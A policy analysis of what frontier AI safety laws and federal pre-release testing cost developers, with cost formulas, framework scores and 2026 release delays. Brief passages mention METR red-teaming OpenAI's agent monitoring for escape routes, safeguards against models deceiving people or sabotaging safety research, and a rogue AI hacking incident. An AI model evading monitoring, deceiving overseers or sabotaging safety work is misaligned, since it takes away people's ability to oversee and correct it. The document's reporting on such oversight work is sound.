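Other papers repeated the numbers without some of their conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives €400,000 as the possible cost of bringing "some AI systems and models" into compliance, then presents 17% of development costs as another way of stating the same point. The two figures measure different things. If both described one system, it would have cost about €2.4 million to develop, a figure that neither CEPS nor the Center gives. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the 17% to Laurer and colleagues as a share of the total expense of "an AI system". It omits that the figure applies only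 to high-risk systems and assumes the company starts from nothing, though it does say that the €400,000 concerns only some types of system.

Applying 17% to a frontier model gives absurd results. The Future Society puts the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million, so compliance would cost about €78 million, about 75 times the group's own estimate. The percentage came from adding up staff hours for much smaller systems. It can't be applied to large ones because the time needed to write documents grows far more slowly than the cost of training.

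The €400,000 estimate applies a little better to other cases, because it is an amount of money for a task that does not depend much on compute. The Future Society reused most of it in a memo, taking €330,000 for the quality management system from the top of the study's range. That figure makes up 40% of the memo's estimated compliance cost for the smallest model and 23% for the largest. The memo leaves out yearly maintenance, but it also assigns the whole set-up cost to a single model, which overstates the cost per model for a company that releases several.

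Totals in the billions depend largely on how many businesses a rule covers. California's economists estimated that the privacy rules on risk assessments would cost a business $6,768 in the first year, which is 120 hours at an average wage of $56.40. They multiplied this by 52,326 businesses to get a high estimate of $354 million. Rinehart replaced the wage with the consultants' $148 an hour, which raises the cost per business to $17,760, and his most extreme ten-year total for that rule is $32 billion. Frontier AI laws that cover only a handful of developers would not produce totals this way, and such totals can't be used to estimate what one frontier developer would pay.

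### California and New York

Official fiscal analyses of state bills estimate government spending, not developers' costs. In California, the legislature's appropriations committees analyze spending by the state and local governments, and the fiscal section of a New York sponsor's memo has the same purpose. A low figure in either means only that the state expects to spend little. California does assess the cost to businesses when an agency writes a major regulation, which is why the privacy rules have an official number of hours. SB 53 puts its main duties in the statute itself, so they did not go through that assessment.

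The formula at the start of this section still works for SB 53, but the hours are guesses. At $148 an hour, a small frontier developer that spends 80 hours on its transparency report, whistleblower notices and a procedure for reporting incidents would pay $11,840. A large developer must also write a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments and report on internal use every three months. If all this work takes 1,000 hours in the first year, it would pay $148,000. Even if the true number of hours is ten times higher, the cost is under $1.5 million. The costs are small because the law prescribes documents and leaves the choice of tests to the developer. New York's law adds few hours, since a developer can reuse most of what it wrote for California.

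The cost of legal advice is harder to estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. A cautious company might have lawyers review every test plan and every departure from its framework, though the statute doesn't list such reviews as a duty. Another company might have lawyers read the framework once. The difference in legal fees could easily exceed the cost of writing the framework.

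An estimate of a large developer's costs must also include New York's fee, which a calculation based only on developers' tasks and hours would miss. In the earlier invented example, the developer's share is $600,000, about four times the $148,000 for a year of writing and reporting under SB 53.

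## What large developers already do and spend

Cost estimates based on a rule's text include all the work the rule requires. The largest developers were already doing much of that work before any law required it, so their incremental cost is lower than the full cost. The difference varies by company and duty. Developers' published policies, system cards and survey answers are the best guide to C₀, the amount they would have spent without the rule.

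### Safety frameworks

Publishing written safety frameworks is the longest-running voluntary practice. Companies began doing so in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

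The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, listed the framework versions in force that autumn. OpenAI's dated from April 2025, Anthropic's from May, Meta's from July, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from September. All five companies therefore had a framework before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The xAI and Google DeepMind versions came out after the EU's duties began on 2 August 2025, so they are weaker evidence of what those companies would have written without a law.

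Writing a framework costs little compared with carrying it out. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said most of theirs was in operation, and OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. xAI did not return the survey. Since January 2026, large developers have risked a penalty in California if they fail to follow their published frameworks.

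### Release documents, tests and notices

Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model, describing its capabilities, safety tests and risk assessments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish similar documents. For these companies, SB 53's basic transparency report adds perhaps a page, since the seven required items are facts such as the release date and the supported languages. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

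Tests for dangerous capabilities were less common than documents. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for abilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites this finding. California and New York don't require any particular test, so a company that ran few tests could comply by describing them accurately. The EU's Code requires signatories to assess four named risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

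The Code goes furthest beyond existing practice on harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the Code, describes the company's approach to this risk as still exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release deals with manipulation better than testing it beforehand. If the AI Office disagreed, OpenAI would have to develop new tests.

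Before these laws, companies also had few firm rules on telling the authorities about dangerous models. OpenAI said in the 2026 survey that it had no written policy of notifying any outside body when a model exceeds the level of risk that would bar its release. Google DeepMind's framework states only that the company aims to share information with governments where appropriate. The incident reports that SB 53 and the Code require are therefore mostly new. Each report is short, and the larger expense is the staff and software needed to detect incidents and decide which ones must be reported. Companies already had part of that system because they need it to fix faults in their own products.

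### Outside evaluation

The five companies differed most in how they used outside evaluators. The table shows what each did for its leading model of 2025, as the Future of Life Institute recorded it that November.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Fullest access given | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Early versions of the model | Not stated |
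| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and the US and UK government institutes | A version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, unnamed | The model with safety filters off | Three to five weeks |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Some, unnamed | A version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks |

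OpenAI would have had to find few new testers under the Code. Microsoft's red team, one of its nine testers, might not have counted because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. Meta would have had to find all of its testers.

Meta's practice had changed by the 2026 survey, in which it listed eight outside organisations, including Apollo Research for deception and loss of control, and Irregular for cybersecurity. The EU's duties and SB 53 both took effect after the release of Llama 4, so the law may have prompted the change. But Meta had also moved to a new line of models, Muse Spark, and the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

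Besides a list of testers, the Code calls for sufficient time, computing budgets, engineering support and adequate access, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The summary's example of adequate access includes a model's activations (the internal signals it computes while producing an answer). In the 2026 survey, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each reported the fullest access they had given, and none had given access to activations. All three also capped the number of queries evaluators could make, though at higher levels than for ordinary customers. Giving access to a model's internals would require secure facilities and staff to supervise them, which would cost more than issuing a password to a test version.

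Evaluators are scarce as well. METR did not evaluate OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 before release, and OpenAI cited METR's limited capacity as one reason. A developer that can afford an evaluation may still fail to find a qualified evaluator in time, and the Code makes an exception for that case.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond testing before each release and let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The EU, California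 and New York don't require anything like this, and both companies took it on voluntarily, so its cost belongs in C₀.

### How existing frameworks compare with the duties

Whether a company "already complies" depends on how closely one reads its documents. In a 2025 report described by CSIS, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' public frameworks with the measures in the safety chapter of the EU's Code and found a great deal of alignment.

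*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, rates developers much less favorably. It scores all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. The table shows the scores for the five largest developers and the median for all twelve. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

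| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

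Anthropic's 34% is a score against criteria that SaferAI took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and describes as an aspiration. It doesn't measure how far Anthropic met its legal duties. SaferAI lowered scores for phrases such as "may consider" and gave no credit for good practice that a company had left out of its framework. The scoring also involved judgement. SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

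The two studies are compatible because a framework can cover every topic in the Code and still be vague about most of them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Signatories to the Code are expected to define and assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, including oversight and assurance. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, which scored between 12% and 16% on governance, might have to create posts or committees that their frameworks don't mention, and the salaries would cost far more than adding a description to the framework.

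In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that companies' practices fell short of the Code and other emerging standards. Its review panel pointed to gaps including a lack of independent oversight and measurable thresholds. Full compliance with the Code would therefore probably cost these companies more than a glance at their published frameworks suggests. This shortfall matters less in California, where a developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic and can choose an approach it already follows.

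The Code's standard can also rise. It requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, so a developer may have to do more whenever another improves its methods. The peer ceiling, which counts only practices already in some company's framework, roughly indicates how far the standard could rise. It is 54%, three times the median.

### The first year under SB 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying. Anthropic says much of the framework builds on practices it had followed for years. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

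OpenAI later made the same choice. It published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The new document is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of a fuller framework for the EU. It uses SB 53's measure of catastrophe, adds the EU's category of harmful manipulation, and explains how OpenAI decides whether an incident must be reported to the authorities.

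For both companies, the visible result of the law is a second document that overlaps heavily with the voluntary policy. Lawyers and safety staff must keep the two consistent, which adds a modest cost. Keeping the documents separate may also limit legal risk, since SB 53's penalty for breaking a published framework probably doesn't cover a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

A template by METR also shows how much SB 53 added. In August 2025, METR wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's Code. In November it issued a new version that also covered SB 53, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) prints the two versions side by side. The main new section covers reports on risks from internal use, which only the American laws require. Most of the other headings stayed much the same, so a company that has written a framework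 for the EU has little left to write for California. METR put the text in the public domain for anyone to use, but warns that it may not fully comply with either set of rules.

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at that rating against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state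 law but did not announce an investigation.

If OpenAI was right, a few hours of a lawyer's time spent on clearer drafting would have avoided the dispute. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI would have had to build and test more safeguards before release, which could have taken weeks. The cost of SB 53 to a large developer depends heavily on the promises it writes for itself.

Complying with SB 53 is also cheap because the law leaves a lot out. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that it did not apply to a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. A wider definition of a reportable incident would mean more reports and investigations.

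Two think tanks reviewed SB 53 in late 2026, and both treated it as a first step. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. California still has to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Each choice could change the workload. Requiring detailed frameworks, for example, would expose the vagueness that SaferAI found. Carnegie also expects California to need stronger outside assessment and fuller incident reporting, both of which would raise costs above first-year levels.

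The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The institute also published Rinehart's criticism of official cost estimates, so its support is some evidence that this kind of law looks bearable even to people who worry about compliance costs, though it doesn't measure those costs.

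### Whether past practice is a fair baseline

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalize practices that it and "many other" frontier companies already followed. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, said only "a few" developers had such practices. The records above fit Anthropic's description better for frameworks and Lawfare's better for testing and outside evaluation.

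Even the frameworks were not purely voluntary. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* accompanied a request that companies publish their safety policies. In Seoul in 2024, companies made commitments to governments, and by then the EU was adopting its AI Act. To the extent that companies were preparing for regulation or trying to prevent it, C₀ is lower than their past spending, and the incremental cost of regulation as a whole is higher.

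Company practice also shaped the laws. CSIS concludes that the two developed together, with the same few companies advising lawmakers on each text. State bills that resembled industry practice passed, while more demanding ones failed. In July 2025 legislators added to SB 53 a duty to retain an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote. The gap between SB 53 and the leading companies' practice is therefore small partly because of how legislators wrote the law, so it is weak evidence of what a stricter law would cost.

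A legal duty also means a company is no longer free to drop a practice it adopted voluntarily. Anthropic counts this as a benefit, since developers can no longer quietly abandon their commitments as competition grows. The *AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain danger levels. SB 53 now requires developers to publicly justify such a change if the pledge is part of the framework they publish under the law.

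### What tests, evaluators and staff cost

The computing cost of a single test can be very low. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The median run cost $168. The *AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited software flaws for under $50 in its cheapest runs.

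Building the test costs far more than running it. The $168 leaves out the work of designing the network, checking that the task was fair and interpreting the results. If four engineers on $500,000 a year each spent six months on a test of this kind, their pay would come to $1 million, enough to pay for about 6,000 runs. A developer can reuse the test until newer models solve it too easily for the result to be informative, which may not take long because models are improving quickly.

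Fees for outside evaluators are harder to establish. Google DeepMind said in the 2026 survey that it pays evaluators for their time regardless of what they conclude, but it gave no amounts. OpenAI gives evaluators free use of its models and reported no financial ties to METR or to the American and British government institutes. Taxpayers and donors therefore pay for part of its outside testing. If developers had to pay for all of their outside testing, their costs would rise even if the amount of testing stayed the same.

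METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a test in which two researchers spent three weeks looking for ways an AI agent could escape OpenAI's monitoring. At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day for an evaluator, their combined 30 working days would cost roughly $90,000. Six assessors working inside a company for 220 days a year would cost just under $4 million at the same rate.

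Acting on the findings can cost much more than the assessment. The researchers found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) states that the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This monitoring uses computing power for as long as training continues.

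Safety staff are probably the largest regular expense, but the big companies don't disclose how many they have. When the 2026 survey asked for the number of technical staff in each safety team, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers, while Z.ai, a smaller Chinese developer, answered "10+". OpenAI did mention its nonprofit foundation's pledge to invest at least $1 billion within a year, but that money also goes to curing disease, so it isn't a measure of safety spending.

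Some of the spending that helps developers comply with AI laws also serves commercial purposes. OpenAI's compliance document cites security standards such as ISO 27001 and regular outside audits of its controls, which many business customers expect from any software supplier. A company would pay for most of that without an AI law. Protecting model weights from well-equipped thieves goes further, but a developer also has a strong commercial reason to do it, since the weights are among its most valuable property.

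### These costs against revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $17.6 billion for the quarter, or about $70 billion a year at that rate.

The table below estimates what a generous testing and compliance programme would cost a company of that size. The quantities are invented and meant to be high, except for the $168 and the evaluators' daily rate.

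| Item | Assumption | Kind of cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 100 tasks, 10 attempts each at $168, five rounds for each of six models | Computing | $5 million |
| Building tests | 10 new test environments at $1 million each | Labour | $10 million |
| Outside assessors | Six people, 220 days at $3,000 | Labour | $4 million |
| Safety and legal staff | 50 people at $1 million each | Labour | $50 million |
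| Total | | | $69 million |

The total is just under 0.1% of Anthropic's operating costs, and more than 90% of it is labour. This is the full cost of the programme, and the incremental cost would be lower because Anthropic already ran tests, published system cards and employed safety researchers.

An operating loss doesn't change the comparison much. A company that loses money must borrow, raise money from investors or cut something else to pay for compliance. But a quarter of the $69 million is about 3% of Anthropic's third-quarter loss, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

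Google DeepMind and Meta can draw on even larger sums. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, and Meta planned up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The same $69 million is 0.03% of Alphabet's figure and 0.05% of Meta's.

California's penalties are also small on this scale. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, about every eight minutes. A fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover under the EU's AI Act would be about $2 billion at that rate, which gives the company a far stronger financial reason to comply with the EU's rules.

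Testing and compliance would have to cost about $700 million a year, ten times the total in the table, to reach 1% of Anthropic's operating costs. Continuous monitoring might cost that much because its cost grows with the use of AI, but more documents or one-off tests probably wouldn't. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it checks its internal coding agents with a frontier-class model at its highest reasoning effort. If a company spent $10 billion a year on computing for its own agents and monitoring added 5% to that, the monitoring would cost $500 million. SB 53 doesn't require such monitoring, but a large developer that promises it in its SB 53 framework must keep paying for it until it publishes a change to the framework.

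## Delays where governments test models before release

A few weeks of delay can cost a large developer more than a year of testing and compliance does. The generous testing and compliance programme priced above came to about $69 million a year, and a company that expects several million dollars a day from a new model could lose that much in under a month. But a government test doesn't delay the release if officials run it while the developer is still running its own tests and finish no later than the developer does.

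The cost of a delay can be written as:

D = (d × i) + L

Here d is the number of days later the developer releases the model than it otherwise would have, i is the income lost per day, and L is the value of any lead over rivals that the developer loses. The delay can differ greatly from the length of the test. A 30-day test adds no delay if it starts early enough, while a two-day test adds a month if officials take four weeks to begin.

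### A worked example

All the assumptions here are invented:

- The developer will finish its own tests in time to release the model on 1 June.
- The government's test takes 30 days, and the developer waits for it to end.
- The new model would bring in an extra $3 million a day, after the cost of running it.
- A rival releases a similar model on 10 June. If the developer's model isn't out by then, 200 business customers choose the rival. Each would have been worth $100,000 to the developer after the delay ended.

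If the government receives the model on 1 May, its test ends on 31 May and the delay cost is zero. If it receives the model on 20 May, the test ends on 19 June, 18 days late. The developer then loses $54 million in income (18 days at $3 million a day) and $20 million from lost customers. The total, $74 million, is slightly more than the compliance programme costs for the whole year.

The result depends heavily on i, which developers don't publish. Only the extra income from the new model counts, because customers keep paying for the company's older models while they wait. The assumed $3 million is about 1.6% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The developer can also use the idle chips for other work, such as research. A start-up with a single product has no older model to sell, so a delay could cost it nearly all its expected income, though the amount would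 be much smaller.

### Federal access before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, is the federal government's main tester of frontier models. By June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to CSIS. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave CAISI's parent agency access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for telling the public about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

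The government wanted a more formal arrangement after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early.

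Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered, using a classified benchmark of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Unlike under SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, a developer can't work out from its own records whether a model will be covered, because the order has no compute or revenue threshold.

Under the order, the government may have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The partners' early access comes before the public launch, and the order sets no length for it. Press accounts often leave out this step and describe the government's access as 30 days before public release. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did. How much of that time counts as delay depends on what the developer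 would have done without the government's review.

Thirty days is also a maximum, and the order does not require developers to wait for a verdict. It rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Even so, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the full period. A company that knows about a 30-day review months ahead can schedule its own work around it, so predictable rules reduce delay even when the review is no shorter.

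#### What the framework reportedly contains

Officials completed the framework around 1 August and went through it with invited companies on 4 August. The government kept the text private, so its contents are known only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It apparently doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside it.

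The framework also exempts open models, whose weights the developer publishes so that anyone can download and run them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports this exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. An American developer of open models would therefore face no delay from the framework, however large its model. The exemption is odd as a safety measure, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. According to the article, however, open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones.

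Officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to the version they would release. Testing a near-final version gives more useful results, since later training can change what a model can do. It also pushes the government's test towards the end of development, when less of the developer's own testing remains to be done at the same time.

Axios reported other conditions that could cost money. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and fewer employees would have access. If those limits apply only to government staff, they mainly protect the developer's property, which would fit the order's requirement for safeguards against insiders. If they also apply to the developer's staff, engineers who use an unreleased model to write code or run experiments might lose access to it for a month. The developer would bear that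 cost even if the model were released on time.

### Releases reported as delayed in summer 2026

OpenAI held back two releases between June and September 2026, for different reasons. The table also includes a Google model that the government received early, because listing only delays would make early access look slower than it is.

| Model | Dates | Reported delay | Main reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
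| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Broad launch planned for 26 June; took place on 9 July | 13 days | A government request, made while the federal rules were unfinished; CAISI tested the model during the wait |
| Google, 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google disclosed on 21 July that the government had received it before release | None reported | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI announced a slowdown in early August; release began on 3 September | Several weeks | OpenAI's own safety rules |

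#### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

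OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model was going into a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI launched the model broadly on 9 July.

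The delay was 13 days, counting from Altman's planned date. At the invented $3 million a day, that would have cost OpenAI $39 million, less whatever the preview customers paid. But OpenAI may have spent part of the wait on work it meant to do anyway. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. If OpenAI would have held the model back for those tests anyway, the government added almost no delay. Altman's post suggests that it would not have, and that the company fitted the extra testing into a wait it had to accept. The government therefore plausibly added between 0 and 13 days, and Altman's account points to the upper end.

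OpenAI had already spent 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) attacking its own system. At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, this cost $1.4 million, or about half a day's income in the example. For a company of this size, when testing ends matters far more than what the tests cost.

The lead OpenAI lost is harder to value. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's competing model, Fable 5, on 30 June, nine days before GPT-5.6 became widely available. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the week of OpenAI's launch (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Some customers may have chosen a rival during those weeks, but no published figures show how many did.

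Testing and unsettled rules both contributed to the delay. OpenAI attributed the staggered launch to the lack of a finished framework, and told customers in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* only that general access would come "in the coming weeks". With a framework in place, CAISI might have received the model in May and finished by the planned date. But Altman said the company made "many changes" after its discussions with officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". If those changes fixed real weaknesses, OpenAI benefited from the delay and would have had to do that work even under a fixed timetable.

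#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next delay resulted from its own preparedness framework, a voluntary policy it first published in 2023. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. The framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans.

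OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying customers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the company's Critical level and described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. SiliconANGLE put the delay at several weeks. OpenAI had announced no earlier release date, so nobody outside the company can calculate the delay as precisely as for GPT-5.6.

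The government may also have tested Astra during August, but the wait was reportedly caused by OpenAI's own policy. Attributing those weeks to federal access would overstate the delay it causes. The case also shows that a developer will sometimes accept a delay of several weeks without a legal order, which is evidence about C₀, the spending and waiting a developer would have accepted without any rule.

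### The export-control order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order was the most disruptive federal action of the summer, though it did not require developers to notify the government or give it access to models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, according to a letter by five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

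The order relied on laws governing the transfer of sensitive technology, a use that Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented. It cut off users' access to models that were already on the market, so those 18 days shouldn't be counted as a delay caused by testing before release.

The order may still have affected later releases. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it was an implicit threat that made it hard for companies to refuse a "voluntary" review. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was creating "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". If they are right, OpenAI accepted its 13-day delay partly to avoid something worse, and the framework burdens developers more than its text suggests.

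The White House rejects this account. After reports that it had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Axios's source said OpenAI began cooperating on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models, so OpenAI can't have started cooperating out of fear of a similar order, though that fear may be why it accepted the limited launch two weeks after the Anthropic order.

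The senators were more concerned with unpredictability than with testing. They wrote that developers unsure whether the government will restrict a model may delay deployment or move resources away from frontier work, and that customers may avoid building on American models. As evidence they pointed to a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the order, though a share price can rise for many reasons. The effects they describe are plausible and would raise costs even for companies whose models the government never examines, but the letter names no developer that postponed a release out of uncertainty alone. The senators asked for a public process based in statute.

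### The objection to an unpublished framework

The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to three sources cited in Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order makes the benchmark classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework itself is unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that had not been publicly settled, including which models the framework covers.

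On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump to release the framework. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might withhold some parts for national security, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that sharing a framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. They also said it could entrench the largest companies' models and encourage regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them.

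Stan (2026) makes the same argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The formula for delay cost shows how the advantage could work. A company that has read the framework knows which version of a model to submit, when to submit it and what security to prepare, so it can run the government's review alongside its own tests and lose no income. A company that hasn't read it may discover the requirements when its model is nearly ready, and then lose income while it waits up to 30 days for the same review.

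Reports differ on how many companies the administration left out of its discussions. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, wrote that it generally excluded smaller and open-source companies. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. However, only those three are reported to have commented on a draft before the deadline.

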